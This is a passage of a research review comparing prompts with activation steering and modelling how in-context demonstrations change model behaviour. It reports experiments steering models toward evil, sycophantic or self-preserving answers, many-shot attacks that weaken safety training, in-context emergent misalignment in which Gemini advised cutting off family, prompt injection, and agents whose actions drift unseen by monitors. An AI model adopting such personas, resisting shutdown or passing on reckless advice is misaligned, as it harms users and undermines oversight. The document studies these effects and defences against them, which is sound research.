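A prompt also changes the activations, since that is the only way it can affect the output. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change in *Steer Like the LLM*. They had a model write a response with a steering instruction in the prompt, then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and took the difference in activations at each token of the response.

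A standard steering vector makes the same change to the activations at every token. By contrast, instructing Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic strongly altered its activations at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have become more or less flattering, but hardly altered them elsewhere. Similar patterns appeared for other traits and models.

They then built a form of activation steering that could copy this unevenness:

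$$a_i' = a_i + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot a_i + b)\, z$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation at token *i*, *z* is the steering vector and *α* sets the overall strength. *w* and *b* determine how strongly to steer at each token. If *w* · *a*ᵢ + *b* is 3 at the end of a sentence and −1 in the middle of one, steering adds 3*αz* at the first position and nothing at the second. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and *z* until the steered activations without the instruction are as close as possible to the activations with it. The training data contained only responses in which the instruction had worked, so steering could in principle work better than the instruction.

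The main test was to make models act as if they were evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly the responses expressed the trait when they were as coherent as the responses produced by prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Same strength at every token, trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
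| Strength varies by token, trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Same strength at every token, trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength varies by token, trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering that imitated the prompt matched prompting and sometimes beat it. Varying the strength by token added 9 to 25 points when the researchers steered a single layer, but made little difference when they steered all of them. The researchers suggest that when every token is steered equally, the model's later layers partly redistribute the effect to the places where a prompt would have acted. So prompting does affect some tokens more than others, but training on the prompt's activations and steering every layer account for more of the improvement.

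The full method also beat prompting on AxBench at layer 20, by 0.87 to 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B and by 1.12 to 1.08 on Gemma 2 9B, though on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Prompting did better on instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B followed them 86% of the time when they were in the prompt and 72% of the time with the best activation method. One direction can push a model toward dividing its answer into sections, but it can't specify how many.

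### Side effects

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is relevant and fluent. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a wider test, SteerScope, which also covers knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. In October 2026 they reported results for 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models.

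No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. On the 9-billion-parameter model, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven other measures, each adjusted for its range. The average weights all eleven measures equally, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures, so a developer who cares about only one kind of damage could reach a different conclusion.

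The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The last column compares the improvement in the overall AxBench score on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts with the improvement on English ones.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance score | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Fixed instruction naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 98% |
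| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

A plain instruction to include the concept reduced relevance nearly three times as much as a prompt that a language model had written for that concept did. People who compare a hasty prompt with a carefully tuned vector may therefore underestimate prompting.

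Activation steering still has the advantage of adjustable strength. A developer can raise the strength until the behaviour is as pronounced as needed, and accept the damage. At low strengths, some methods even improved a few of the other measures, and reversing the direction of the vector removed or reversed those gains. This suggests that the vectors affect other behaviour along with the concept, which does not fit well with Ostermann and colleagues rating them highly for leaving other behaviour alone.

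### A push at the start

If much of the damage comes from steering at every token, steering at fewer tokens might do less damage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added a steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, which they call prefix steering. For example, after being steered toward refusal at a single token, a model that was asked how to make a synthetic opioid began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering.

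The experiments covered five tasks on four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and measured general ability with standard questions on knowledge and mathematics. Steering briefly kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and preserved more of the models' general ability. It even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

Steering fewer tokens calls for a stronger push. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu worked out the strength *β* at a single position *j* that best replaces a strength *λ* at a whole set of positions *S*:

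$$\beta = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

The *a*'s are the attention weights, which measure how much the head draws on each position. If the whole set of positions receives 40% of the head's attention and the single position receives 10%, the push at the single position must be four times as strong to match. In a complete model, a stronger push only partly made up for pushing at fewer positions, because each push also changes the text and activations that come after it.

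Zhu and Zhu also proved that, for one attention head, changing an existing token's activations can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof holds everything else in the model fixed, so it doesn't show that prompts and vectors are interchangeable. The experiments also don't settle how a brief change to the activations has a lasting effect. It might leave a lasting change inside the model, or it might alter the first few words of the answer, which then become part of the context.

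### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Developers often want to give a model new information as well as change how it behaves. They can put the information in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways and tested what it could infer from them.

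One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked which of four names fitted. The model was nearly always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost never right, much worse than guessing. It always chose names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

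The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. In one, the model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to recognise that glon are less dangerous than femp. The researchers suspect the prompt helped less here because long contexts full of nonsense words are hard for a model to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, performance with the prompt fell considerably. In a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories, where related statements supported one another, fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts, but worse than the prompt. When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to, it struggled with either method.

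The results also depend on model size. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, was worse at some inferences, including those that combine two statements, when it had the information in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test models from other developers, although others have documented the failure to reverse fine-tuned facts in several such models.

A company that fine-tunes a support model on the sentence "The Leeds office handles refunds above £500" may therefore find that the model cannot say who handles large refunds, while a model with the same sentence in its prompt probably can. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to read the training documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did as well as prompting on the celebrities and better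 on many of the other tests. Like context distillation, this moves what a model can do with a text in its prompt into the weights, but it takes more computing during training.

### How reliably prompts work

A prompt that steers well on average can still fail often. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on format, four small models followed the instruction in their prompt between 62% and 86% of the time. Adding a token-by-token steering vector to the same prompts raised the range to 83–93%, but made the answers less coherent, by six points out of 100 for Mistral 7B. We can't infer from these models how often the strongest current ones comply, but the results show that combining a prompt with a vector can produce higher compliance than either does alone.

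System prompts also affect some behaviours more than others. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, a system prompt in favour of chasing short-term rewards raised the probability of answers that did so from 49% to 81%, while one against it lowered the probability only to 43%. A prompt encouraging the model to make things up had almost no effect. A vector could outweigh a system prompt. The probability of self-preserving answers was 35% with neither, 26% with a prompt against self-preservation, and 54% when the vector for self-preservation was added to that prompted model.

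Prompts seem to be weakest when they ask a model to go against a habit. Zhu and Zhu asked models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but activation steering worked better than prompting for plain text. They suggest that the models already prefer to box such answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that habit. Activation steering also did better on refusing harmful requests, while prompting did well on sentiment and politeness.

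Companies often use system prompts to suppress a model's existing tendencies, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat and OpenAI did with its models' mentions of goblins. A clearly worded ban is no evidence that the model will obey it, so a company that relies on one needs to measure how often it fails.

Results from base models can make prompting look worse than it is. An and colleagues asked base versions of Llama to rewrite texts at one of three reading levels. With a prompt alone, the 8-billion-parameter model hit the requested level 37% of the time, little better than guessing. Increasing the scores of words typical of that level, just before the model chose each word, raised this to 85%. The comparison doesn't carry over to models trained to follow instructions.

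Prompts are also open to prompt injection, in which someone else's text overrides the developer's instructions, as Heyman and Vandeputte note. A user cannot tell a model to ignore a steering vector, so some researchers hope activation steering will be harder to defeat. But the user's text still changes the activations to which the developer adds the vector, so it can outweigh the vector too.

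## Can we predict when the context will change a model's behaviour?

In some narrow experiments, researchers can predict when the context will change a model's behaviour, once they have measured how the same model behaves under similar conditions. If a user's text can outweigh a steering vector, a developer needs to know how long a prompt can grow before that happens. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the Bayesian account of in-context learning to derive a formula for this length. The formula fits their data closely, but researchers need those data before they can use it. It is much less help in predicting changes that nobody intended, such as bad advice on one subject spreading to others.

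### Demonstrating a persona

Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that a chat model seldom shows by default but can easily imitate. From a collection of personality tests, they took five sets of 1,000 statements, one each for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. The model has to answer whether it would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model cannot match the persona by agreeing with everything.

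A demonstration is one such question with the persona's answer, presented as an earlier exchange in the chat. The researchers put between 0 and 128 demonstrations in the prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer on a new question. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona, using vectors made with Panickssery and colleagues' method and added at the single layer where they worked best. For each combination of steering strength and number of demonstrations, they averaged the results over 100 random choices of demonstrations. They ran the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated them on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the instruction-tuned version of each.

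The probability of the persona's answer hardly changed over the first demonstrations, then rose quickly and levelled off near 100%. Steering toward the persona made the rise come earlier, and steering away delayed it. The transition point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default one.

### Adding up the evidence

The formula for the transition point starts from Bayes' rule, written in logarithms:

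$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here *c* is the persona, *c*′ is any behaviour that does not match it, and *x* is the prompt. The left side is the log odds of the persona, where 0 means a probability of 50% and −4 means about 2%. The first term on the right is the prior, which Bigelow and colleagues write as a constant *b*. It is negative for a behaviour the model seldom shows.

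The second term is the evidence in the prompt. Every demonstration in these experiments fits the persona, so each should count equally against the default behaviour, and *N* demonstrations should add *γN*. But earlier experiments had found that each further demonstration adds less, in a pattern that fits a power law well. The researchers therefore used *γN*^(1−α), where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the effect shrinks.

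Steering adds a third term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that the log odds rise in a straight line as the activations move along it. Adding the steering vector with strength *m* then adds *a·m* to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, where *a* is a constant that converts strength into log odds. The researchers describe this as a change to the prior. The complete formula is

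$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

with *p* as the probability of the persona's answer. At the transition point the log odds are zero, which gives

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If *a·m* + *b* is already positive, the model favours the persona without any demonstrations and there is no transition to find.

As an invented example, suppose *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of *N*.

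| Demonstrations | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with *a·m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Steering lowers the transition point from 64 demonstrations to 36. Steering equally strongly in the opposite direction would raise it to 100. Steering in the original direction adds only about three percentage points to the probability with no demonstrations, but 23 points with 64. A developer who tested the steering vector with an empty context could easily conclude that it does very little.

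The example of film reviews with swapped labels, which illustrated the Bayesian account, is a special case of this formula. Each demonstration multiplied the odds by nine, so *α* is 0, *γ* is the logarithm of nine and the transition point is 2.1, which is why the answer changed at the third review.

The value of *α* strongly affects how many demonstrations it takes to bring out a rare behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assumed that each further sentence adds the same amount of evidence on average, so making a bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the necessary prompt only a little. In the invented example, lowering *b* from −4 to −8 cuts the initial probability from about 2% to 0.03%. The transition point would double if every demonstration added the same evidence, but with *α* = 0.5 it quadruples, from 64 demonstrations to 256. If Bigelow and colleagues are right that later demonstrations have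 less effect, training that makes a behaviour rarer delays its return by more than Wolf and colleagues' formula implies.

### How closely the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues estimated *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* separately for each persona and model, using 29 steering strengths and 25 different demonstration counts. They then tested the fit in ten rounds. In each round, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, estimated the four numbers from the remaining data and predicted the missing results. The table gives the correlations between predictions and results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

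| Model and task | Probability of the behaviour | Transition point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits the model already favours | 0.87 | not reported |
| Financial news with exchanged sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |

In the last row, the model had to learn a new assignment of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rather than a persona, which took far more demonstrations. Llama 3.1 70B, the one larger model, adopted the personas after only a few.

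These correlations are high partly because the models reached the plateau after relatively few demonstrations. A large share of the averages is therefore close to 100%, where most S-shaped curves would agree. A correlation also ignores constant errors, so it would still be perfect if every predicted transition point were twice the true one.

The formula describes averages over 100 prompts, which seriously limits its use for safety. A developer who has to rule out a behaviour needs to know whether an average of 20% means that the model gives the persona's answer with 20% probability on every prompt, or that it is almost certain to give that answer on one prompt in five.

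Steering also follows the formula only at strengths between −3 and 3 for the three dark personas in Llama 3.1 8B, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. With much stronger steering, the model's answers fell to chance, even after many demonstrations of the persona. Some models did not respond to steering at all, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the concept in a way that one direction cannot capture, or may not represent it clearly enough for their method to find. They used only one method for making vectors and treated every choice as one between two concepts.

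### Forecast or fit?

The theory did make one real prediction, about how steering and demonstrations combine. If steering changes only the prior and demonstrations change only the evidence, their effects on the log odds should add. The formula therefore has no interaction term, and it would have fitted poorly if steering had made each demonstration count for more. It fitted well over most of the combinations the researchers tried. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) already builds on this result to influence what a model learns in further training, although only in the range where prompts and vectors change the output predictably.

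Earlier experiments had already found the S-shaped curve, so the theory did not predict it in advance. The researchers put *α* into the formula to match the shrinking effect of demonstrations that those experiments had found. The theory also does not supply the four numbers. To predict behaviour at a steering strength they had left out, the researchers used results for the same persona and model at other strengths, with up to 128 demonstrations. Anyone with those results could read the transition point for a prompt without steering directly from the data.

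A more useful forecast would start from short prompts and predict what long ones do. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried this in small models. They used a slightly different formula from the Bayesian account:

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, and *ρ*₊ and *ρ*₋ are the priors of the demonstrated task and of the alternatives. *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities they assign to the demonstrated answer, and *K* sets how much evidence one demonstration carries. With *K* = 1 and the film-review example's priors and probabilities, the formula reproduces that example's results.

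Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues. They then fitted this formula and three competitors to curves of the probability of the right answer against the number of demonstrations. They fitted each formula once to the whole curve and once to only the first 5% of the points, to test how well it predicted the rest. The errors in the table are relative to the average probability.

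| Formula | Error, using the whole curve | Error, predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Power law with an upper bound | 0.027 | 0.114 |

The four formulas are practically indistinguishable when fitted to the whole curve. They differ only in their forecasts, and the Bayesian formula's was the best. So a close fit to the whole curve, even with a correlation of 0.98, is weak evidence that the theory behind a formula is right. Arora and colleagues could also check their estimated priors, which were roughly even, against the true ones, because they had generated the documents evenly from five sources. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on web text.

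Arora and colleagues also fitted the formula to real models of up to 405 billion parameters. They concluded that many demonstrations can weaken safety training, because the training lowers the prior of a harmful behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn from context.

Neither group tried the hardest forecast, which is to estimate the numbers on some behaviours or models and use them to predict the transition point of another. If developers could predict the numbers for a new behaviour from, say, the model's answers without any demonstrations, they could list the risky behaviours before release. At present they have to put demonstrations of each behaviour in the context and observe the effect.

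### Equal answers, unequal evidence

Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts what a model will answer now, but not necessarily how the model will respond to what it reads next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this difference with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a fair coin. But after one more head, a Bayesian with no initial opinion about the coin would raise the probability of heads to 60% in the first case and only to 51% in the second.

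The formula already allows a mild version of this. In the invented example, 64 demonstrations without steering and 36 with it both give the persona a probability of 50%. After 16 more demonstrations, the probability is 62% without steering and 65% with it.

Li and colleagues found larger differences in real models, and found them where an ideal reasoner would show none. They gave models either the full record of 64 tosses or a summary of how many heads and tails there were, which is the same evidence. They picked cases in which both led the model to the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses. In four of six open models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only in Qwen3 32B did the estimate move similarly in both cases.

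How a model weighs a summary compared with a full record matters for long-running agents, because the software around them often replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary. A model may give the same answers just after the replacement but change them more or less easily later on. Among the nine open models that Li and colleagues tested, the largest of which has 397 billion parameters, larger models did no better. But when some of them wrote out the counts and reasoned from the totals before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, close to the correct value, whether they saw a record or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about the right weight.

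In the same study, Li and colleagues found a limit to Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering. When they applied the vector the whole time the model was reading, as Bigelow and colleagues had, it added a constant to the log odds, as the formula requires. They then applied it as a single push, only at the last few positions of a record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% and 24% of the push's effect remained in the two 8-billion-parameter models, while a real difference in the record kept 42% and 43% of its effect. A neutral passage about a town library, as long as the new tosses, left the push's effect in place, so the new evidence had removed it rather than the extra text.

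Qwen3.8 27B kept the effect of a single push about as well as it kept the effect of real evidence. It is still unclear why. The model is newer and larger than the other two and has a different architecture. Zhu and Zhu's finding that a brief push at the start of an answer can have a large effect probably holds best when nothing in the later text contradicts the push.

Li and colleagues also derived their own predictions from the smaller models and fixed them before running the larger ones. Their predictions about what determines the weight of the evidence were right in five of six cases, and their predictions about the form this takes were right in three of eight.

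### Bad advice that spreads

In all these experiments, researchers measured the same behaviour they had demonstrated. Developers also worry about effects they did not think to measure, such as emergent misalignment, in which a model picks up one narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt can also cause it. They explained it as a conflict between behaving safely and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first made the misalignment worse.

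*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* measured how much the effect of harmful examples depends on the way the prompt presents them. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. One version presented them as earlier answers by the assistant, and the other presented the same text as documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 general questions, and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave it a very low score for alignment.

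| Model and subject of the advice | Misaligned when the advice was earlier answers | Misaligned when the advice was documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 10.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5, finance | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, finance | 0% | 0% |

One question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. When the reckless advice appeared as earlier answers, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. When the advice appeared as documents, Gemini called the feeling normal and suggested learning some of the language. The effect on Gemini was nearly as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people.

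People who checked a sample without knowing which prompt had produced which answer found the same pattern. The zeros in the last row are less certain because they are based on only 32 answers per model under each condition, and a true rate of up to about 9% could produce none in 32. The zeros are still evidence against the strongest reading of Millière's argument, that a model good at learning from context must also be easy to mislead with it.

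The Bayesian account can explain the results after the fact. Eight reckless answers are evidence of a reckless character, and the same character gives advice on every subject, so the effect spreads to other subjects. Documents, like the abuse a content moderator reads, are weaker evidence of character. But nobody could have used the account to predict that Gemini would be so much more susceptible than GPT-5.5, because that depends on priors nobody had measured.

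The number of examples is harder for Bigelow and colleagues' formula to account for. Under the formula, more demonstrations of a behaviour always make it more likely. But in Gemini, the spread of bad financial advice, measured as a share of coherent answers, fell as demonstrations were added.

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
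| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The researchers noticed that the model refused more often in the longer contexts. They used only one set of examples for this test, so the fall may come from which examples they added rather than how many. If the number is the cause, two concepts are not enough to describe the fall, and the formula would need at least a third. The third concept might be a prompt that looks like an attempt to mislead the model, which becomes more probable as the terrible advice accumulates. The coin-flip labels played the same role in the film-review example.

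The researchers also found a direction in the activations of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, that indicated when the model was continuing bad behaviour, and it worked on new prompts. Steering the model away from this direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers slightly, from 20% to between 13% and 19%, but steering with random directions did about as well. Steering toward it did not raise the rate. Like some directions in AxBench, this one could be used to detect a concept but not to produce it, which Bigelow and colleagues' formula would not predict.

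Developers can counter such attacks with a system message. On Gemini, a message saying that the material in the prompt was untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0 of 105 for each of four combinations of subject and attack. The researchers did not test it against attacks designed to get past it.

### Opinions that move during a conversation

The context can also change a model when nobody has put anything harmful in it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task and then asked again. Some models spent ten rounds discussing moral dilemmas or safety questions with another model that argued the opposite case. Others read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or researched such figures themselves, and answered questions about policies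 such as gun control. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion by the other side | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Models from different companies tend to disagree on the debate questions. A model's opinion on such questions is probably weak, so the rates would be lower for firmer positions. The percentages also include any changes of answer that would have happened if the researchers had asked the same question twice. All of the models are from 2025.

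Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks with tools, in which the choice of tool implied a position. The models' actions sometimes changed less than their stated positions and sometimes more. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position 24.9% of the time and its actions 40.0% of the time. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases and its actions in 9.9%. A developer who monitors a long-running agent by asking for its views could therefore miss changes in what it does.

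The timing differed as well. When another model tried to persuade them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions mostly in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A formula for one transition point would need one set of parameters for stated positions and another for actions, although the evidence in the context is the same.

### Earlier tasks that get in the way

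Real contexts often contain several tasks in a row, and earlier tasks can interfere with later ones. To study this, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on two kinds of function: linear functions, whose output is a weighted sum of two inputs, and quadratic functions, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs' squares. A test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the network had to predict the next quadratic value.

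The error grew with the number of linear examples that came first. Quadratic examples reduced it, but each one helped less than the one before, and recovery was slower after a long run of linear examples. The same happened with the order reversed. Without any linear examples, three quadratic ones were usually enough to bring the error almost to zero. However, when the prompt contained very few quadratic examples, putting a few linear ones before them reduced the error, possibly because they shifted the network's predictions toward smaller values.

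Recovery depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic examples, but did much worse when the switch went the other way. Networks trained on a random mixture from the beginning recovered least in the original test, although one might expect variety to make them more flexible.

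This persistence may be partly reasonable. The researchers deliberately used a single function for each training sequence, so a Bayesian who had learned from those sequences would never consider that the function might change halfway, and would try to explain all the examples with one rule. Web text often changes subject, so a language model has more reason to expect a switch. Rød and colleagues say their results do not measure how strong the effect is in large language models.

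*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) cites some evidence from language models too, in 2024 work where text-only models lost significant accuracy when the earlier conversation was about a different task. The 2026 paper measures interference as the relative loss compared with a conversation about the same task, so if accuracy is 80% after the same task and 72% after a different one, the interference is 10%. This probably overstates the harm, because earlier questions and answers from the same task work as demonstrations, and part of the loss comes from not having them. A comparison with an empty context would separate that part from the harm done by the different task.

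A model's own replies also become part of its context. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models on six kinds of task, giving the requirements either all at once or over several turns. Performance often fell when the requirements were spread out, and the size of the drop depended on both the task and the model. The models' ranking on single prompts did not predict how well they maintained their performance over several turns.

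Bigelow and colleagues' formula needs an extension to handle two tasks in one context. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried one in *Belief or Circuitry?*, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged 16 ordinary nouns either in a four-by-four grid or in a ring. The prompt was a long walk from word to neighbouring word, with each segment following either the grid or the ring, and the model had to continue it with a valid neighbour. To extend the formula, they gave each arrangement its own prior and transition point, and counted only the share of the context that came from that arrangement.

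As the share of ring segments grew, the transition point for the grid came later. The researchers take this as a sign that the model weighs two hypotheses against each other, but a model that copied earlier pairs of words would also need a longer context if half of it came from the ring. The grid also started from a lower prior than the ring, which the researchers attribute to its greater complexity (24 connections, compared with 16 for the ring). Two arrangements are too few to separate complexity from other reasons the model might favour the ring.

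Their experiments on the model's activations are more convincing. When both arrangements had equal shares, they appeared in the activations at once, in separate directions. Copying the last word's activations in a late layer from a prompt about one arrangement into a prompt about the other moved the predictions almost completely to the first arrangement. It also raised the probability of neighbours that had never appeared together in the second prompt, which copying pairs alone cannot explain. The effect on those unseen pairs emerged only in later layers, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies pairs and infers the arrangement.

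For people who only write prompts, the simplest remedy is to remove text that is no longer relevant. Rød and colleagues describe an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna 13B, an older chat model, answered questions about short stories. The model answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared a prompt. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.
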